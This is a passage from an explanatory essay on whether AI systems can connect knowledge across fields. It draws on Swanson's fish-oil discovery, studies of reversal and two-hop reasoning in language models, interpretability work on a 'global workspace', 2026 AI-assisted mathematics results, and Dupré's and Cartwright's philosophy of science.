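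A useful test would have to measure both faults together, because a system can reduce one by increasing the other. Suppose the farmer's files contain 1,000 notes, of which ten matter today. One system selects eight of the ten and nothing else. Another selects 200 notes, including all ten. The second system misses nothing, but 95% of what it selects is irrelevant, and irrelevant material can cause errors in the next step, as it did in the kiwi problems. A test that measured only one fault would make one of these systems look better than it is.

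The examiner also has to know in advance which ten notes matter, so such a test can only catch omissions that somebody has already thought of. To get around this, investigators could study real decisions that turned out badly and check whether the system had the missing fact stored at the time. If the case of the farmer and the bees ended in an insurance claim, an investigator could look for the neighbour's message in the files and check whether the system had ever opened it.

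## Combining knowledge from different fields

A system can have access to every relevant document and still miss a conclusion that follows from combining them. Medical researchers had missed such a conclusion until 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome using only published articles. In Raynaud's, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close. People who studied fish oil and people who studied Raynaud's didn't cite one another, so nobody had combined their findings. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

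### Swanson's fish oil

*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a search tool for biomedical researchers, describes his steps:

1. Swanson searched for articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. This suggested blood as a possible link, so he searched the articles on blood, leaving out any with Raynaud's in the title.
3. Some of these articles reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
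4. He inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, so the trial supports the idea only modestly.

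Swanson later linked magnesium deficiency to migraine in the same way, and trials testing the link have had mixed results. In 1996 Peikert and colleagues found that attacks fell by 41.6% with magnesium and 15.8% with a placebo, but Pfaffenrath and colleagues found no benefit.

The fish oil link was one of a great many candidates, though it looks obvious in hindsight. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports that when a program ranked possible connections to Raynaud's by the number of links they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th for migraine. The paper also notes that Swanson hadn't run this kind of open search, which starts with only the disease known.

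*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes an attempt to repeat his discovery using only records from before 1986. The researchers found 1,852 terms that could link Raynaud's to something else, of which 148, or 8%, were useful. Fish oil ranked 141st at first, and 80th after they filtered out unpromising links.

If a reviewer judges each of the 1,852 terms correctly 90% of the time, they will keep about 133 of the 148 useful terms, but also about 170 of the 1,704 useless ones. More than half of the terms kept are therefore useless. Each remaining idea may then need a trial like the one in 1989.

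### Facts learned in one direction

A language model has probably processed articles on both fish oil and Raynaud's during training, but training may not connect the two. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 showed that the models of the time could fail to make much simpler connections.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. The effect also appeared, less clearly, with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

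The cause seems to be that training a model to predict the next word teaches it to get from the beginning of a sentence to the end, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model that also learned to fill gaps in the middle of a text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama, which only predicts the next word, scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues got much better results by training models on text in both directions.

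More data alone doesn't remove the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. But the problem affects facts stored in the model's parameters. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt instead, GPT-4 could reverse it easily.

### Two facts from two documents

Swanson's inference needed two facts with a shared middle term. Researchers call a question that requires combining two such facts a two-hop question. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", for example, a model has to identify Russ's spouse, Hay, and recall the city where Hay was born.

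In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of linked facts, so that no model could have seen the answers before. For 450 pairs, they trained models on the separate facts and on two-hop questions, which require combining both facts, to teach them how to do this. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the separate facts, then asked the two-hop questions. The models knew the separate facts almost perfectly. They usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once.

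The order in which a model stores facts might cause some of these failures, but it can't explain scores at chance. A model processes a question through its layers in a fixed order. If the fact about Russ's marriage is in a late layer and the fact about Hay's birthplace is in an early one, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. But facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, and the models still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order.

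The 2024 models could combine facts without writing out their reasoning, but not dependably. They could do it when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one was a real fact from their original training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

The latest results show the same weakness in much bigger models. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and checked that each model could recall every fact in a chain. They tested open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. In a separate condition, they put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 false trails.

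| Facts to join | Facts in the prompt | Facts only in the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 4 | 81% (Kimi) | 12% or less |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

Long chains are harder than the two-fact results would suggest. A chain of four facts has three joins. If each join succeeded 64% of the time, independently of the others, a model would get about 26% of such chains right, but no model got more than 12%.

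Small models can struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) describes a test of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models were given three people's birth years and, for each person, the name of someone else born in the same year. They then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing would score 33%. Only the biggest standard models did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. The perfect two-fact scores in the table suggest that larger models or further training can fix this.

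Researchers are also looking for designs that combine facts better. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built models that run the same layers twice and pass the middle term from one run to the next. Two of the three versions answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly when training rewarded only the final answer. When training rewarded every word, as it does for ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then fell, although the models retained both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence of a similar problem in language models, which often find the middle term but don't use it in later layers.

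For most users, written reasoning avoids this problem. Once a model has written that Russ is married to Hay, Hay's name is in the context window, and the model only has to answer an ordinary question about Hay. Commercial models now routinely reason this way, so scores without written reasoning are a poor guide to how often they would get two-hop questions wrong in practice.

But a two-hop question also specifies what the model needs to find. The phrase "Russ's spouse" identifies the missing step, whereas "Should I spray this afternoon?" doesn't mention bees, even though the answer may depend on them.

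### A fact spread over many hints

Models did better at a task that sounds harder. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes five experiments in which the training documents contained only indirect evidence of a fact. In one, the researchers gave an unnamed city a code number and trained a model on its distances from known cities. No document identified the city, but the model could then say that it was Paris and answer questions about it without writing out its reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

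The difference from two-hop questions probably comes from what training rewards. Treating the unknown city as Paris helps a model predict every distance, so each document pushes the parameters in the same direction. But a model can perfectly predict the sentence about Russ and Hay's marriage and the sentence about Hay's birthplace without connecting them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies the city experiment as induction, which means inferring a common pattern from many observations.

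Swanson's discovery was more like the case of Russ and Hay. The articles on Raynaud's made sense without any reference to fish oil, so a model could learn to predict them well without connecting Raynaud's to fish oil.

### A shared workspace

Models sometimes join facts without writing anything down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives evidence of how they do this. The researchers borrowed the idea of a global workspace from a theory in neuroscience. In this theory, the brain's many specialised processes mostly work separately, but a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it.

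To look for something similar, the researchers used the long list of numbers, h, that a model holds for each token at each layer. They measured how a small change in h affects the corresponding lists at the final layer, for the same token and later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a table of numbers, J, for each layer. They could then read a layer with the formula

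word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning a final list into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are those that h tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers call the part of the model's activity that these words account for the J-space.

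In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it showed up in the model's J-space. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swaps are much stronger evidence than finding the word alone, since the word might have been a by-product that the model didn't use.

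The researchers also tested whether different processes use the same pattern. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed a model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In the full test, which also covered months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

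The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but multi-step reasoning depends on it. When the researchers removed its strongest contents, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less if the model could write out its working.

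About 25 word patterns are active in the J-space at a time. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026, with colleagues), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that many of these overlap. They cite a later analysis that found about six separate ideas at a time, compared with the three or four items that people can usually keep in mind. The farmer's question, with its moth, wind, stream, bees and contract, might just fit in the model's workspace. A model can also look back at anything in its context window, so a small workspace limits it less than it would a person.

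The method has several limits, most of which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It finds only concepts that have a one-token name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so the list "bees", "spray" and "harm" would look the same whether the model had inferred that the spray harms the bees or that it doesn't. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

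The study shows that a language model can have one place, the J-space, where facts from different fields meet. But a concept such as hives has to enter the J-space first, and nobody yet knows what causes that to happen. This is the most important gap in the evidence for the central-system claim.

### Patel's question

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought even a moderately intelligent person with that much medical knowledge would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

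The experiments on separately learned facts partly answer whether one system could bring together knowledge from every field. Training doesn't reliably connect facts from different documents, so a model usually needs both facts in its context window, and someone has to put them there.

Another explanation is that models think only when someone asks them something. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen contrasts this with people, who often have ideas when their minds wander. He proposes a program that keeps picking pairs of concepts, has one model look for a connection between them, and has another discard the uninteresting connections. Trying every pair would be expensive. A million concepts make about 500 billion pairs, which would cost $500 million at a tenth of a cent each. Most of those pairs would produce nonsense, though a program that chose its pairs more cleverly would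 need far fewer.

A third possibility is that models do produce good connections, but nobody can tell them from the bad ones. Checking a medical idea can take years. If this is the main obstacle, discoveries should appear first in fields where checking is quick.

Patel may also have expected too much. Thousands of doctors could have read about both fish oil and Raynaud's, yet Swanson was the first to link them. This makes the lack of discoveries by language models less surprising, but it doesn't fully explain it, because no doctor has read as much as a language model has processed.

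### What the discoveries of 2026 joined

Patel's premise is now out of date in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) reports that AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. Mathematical proofs are also unusually easy to check, because programs such as Lean can verify each step once someone has written the proof in the program's language. This fits the explanation about checking but doesn't prove it, since companies have also put a lot of effort into training models on mathematics.

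A system can solve a hard problem without joining separate fields, but one earlier result did involve a modest connection. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. Peer review was still pending when The Decoder published *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. The two areas are closely related, but the choice of technique surprised a specialist.

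On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The count doesn't show how many combine different fields. At least one probably does, because it proves a case of the Hodge conjecture, which is about a link between topology and algebraic geometry. But people had proposed that link long before, and the model's task was to prove it.

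The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November has been checked more than any of these. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Checkers confirmed that all the files compile, that the theorem is the one Riemann proposed, and that the proof adds no unproven assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the classical hypothesis in a joint statement on 21 November. Alpöge also claims a generalised version.

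The proof is very probably correct, but people don't yet understand it. Alpöge admits he doesn't follow all the arguments. The mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

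This also makes it hard to know which fields the proof combines. Alpöge's notes mention determinants, theta lifts and automorphic forms, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Automorphic forms are highly symmetric functions, and a theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another group. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long a chain of these lifts should be. The proof therefore draws on several branches of mathematics, but number theorists have used these branches together for decades. On this evidence, the proof goes very deep into one field and others closely related to it. LeCun's complaint about driverless cars doesn't affect this conclusion, since it concerned a different kind of ability.

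The proof may connect fields more through its consequences. Mathematicians in many areas have proved results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on that assumption.

The evidence is weaker outside mathematics. On 23 September, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The dispute is about credit, but it matters here because a model that is given the key findings in a conversation doesn't have to connect them from memory. Even if Claude deserves the credit, the discovery isn't clearly a case of combining fields, because enzyme systems are a subject within biochemistry.

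A closer match to Patel's example came in May 2025 from FutureHouse, a research nonprofit. Its system Robin searched the medical literature and proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for another eye disease, dry macular degeneration. The drug had the hoped-for effect on cells in the laboratory, but that is only an early step toward a treatment. Robin's proposal is much like Swanson's work, although the two diseases it connected affect the same organ.

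More ordinary combinations of fields are now easy to find. When Mollick tested Claude Fable 5.2 for One Useful Thing, he asked whether anything about plots is universal, and the model analysed 1,186 stories from around the world. Its conclusion was that the stories share no single shape but that most use the same few parts. This applied data analysis to literature. But Mollick posed the question, and a person also posed the Riemann hypothesis. To meet the central-system claim, a system would have to make useful connections that nobody had asked about.

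A good test would repeat Swanson's discovery with new material. Researchers could take a model whose training ended before someone published an unexpected link between a disease and a treatment, give it only the disease, and count how many of its suggestions they would have to test before reaching the right one. Asking the model whether fish oil might help with Raynaud's would be too easy, because the question already contains the connection.

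### Whether the sciences fit together

Some philosophers doubt that knowledge from every field can be combined. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré argues that there is no single correct way to sort the world into kinds. Botanists of the time put onions in the lily family, but a cook has good reasons to group them with other vegetables. Dupré thinks both groupings are real and neither reduces to the other.

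Nancy Cartwright makes a related argument in *The Dappled World* (1999). She thinks that scientific laws hold only in particular arrangements, many of which people have to build, and that nothing guarantees that one set of laws covers everything. Her best-known example, which she takes from Otto Neurath, is a banknote that the wind blows across a square. Physicists can predict very well how a heavy ball will fall, but they have no model that predicts where the banknote will land. Many people would say that the laws still apply and the calculation is just too hard. Cartwright replies that this is a matter of faith, since the evidence for the laws comes mostly from situations that suit them.

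Applied to the central-system claim, the objection is:

1. Combining knowledge from different fields requires a common framework.
2. The sciences don't share one.
3. So no system could combine knowledge from every field.

The first step is the weak one. The farmer can compare spraying at noon with spraying at dusk if he knows what each field implies about both, without a theory that unites entomology with contract law. Neurath, who wanted the sciences to work together, used the example of a forest fire. Predicting its course requires combining knowledge of weather, plants and the people who might put it out, but none of these fields has to become part of another. Cyc's separate contexts rest on a similar idea.

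Cartwright's argument is harder to answer when the facts from different fields interact. Suppose laboratory tests show that an insecticide is safe for bees at a certain dose and that a fungicide is safe too. A farmer can't conclude that a mixture is safe, because some fungicides make it harder for bees to break down insecticides. A system couldn't infer this from the two results alone, even with both in its context window. Until somebody knows about the interaction or tests the mixture, the best answer a central system could give is that it doesn't know.
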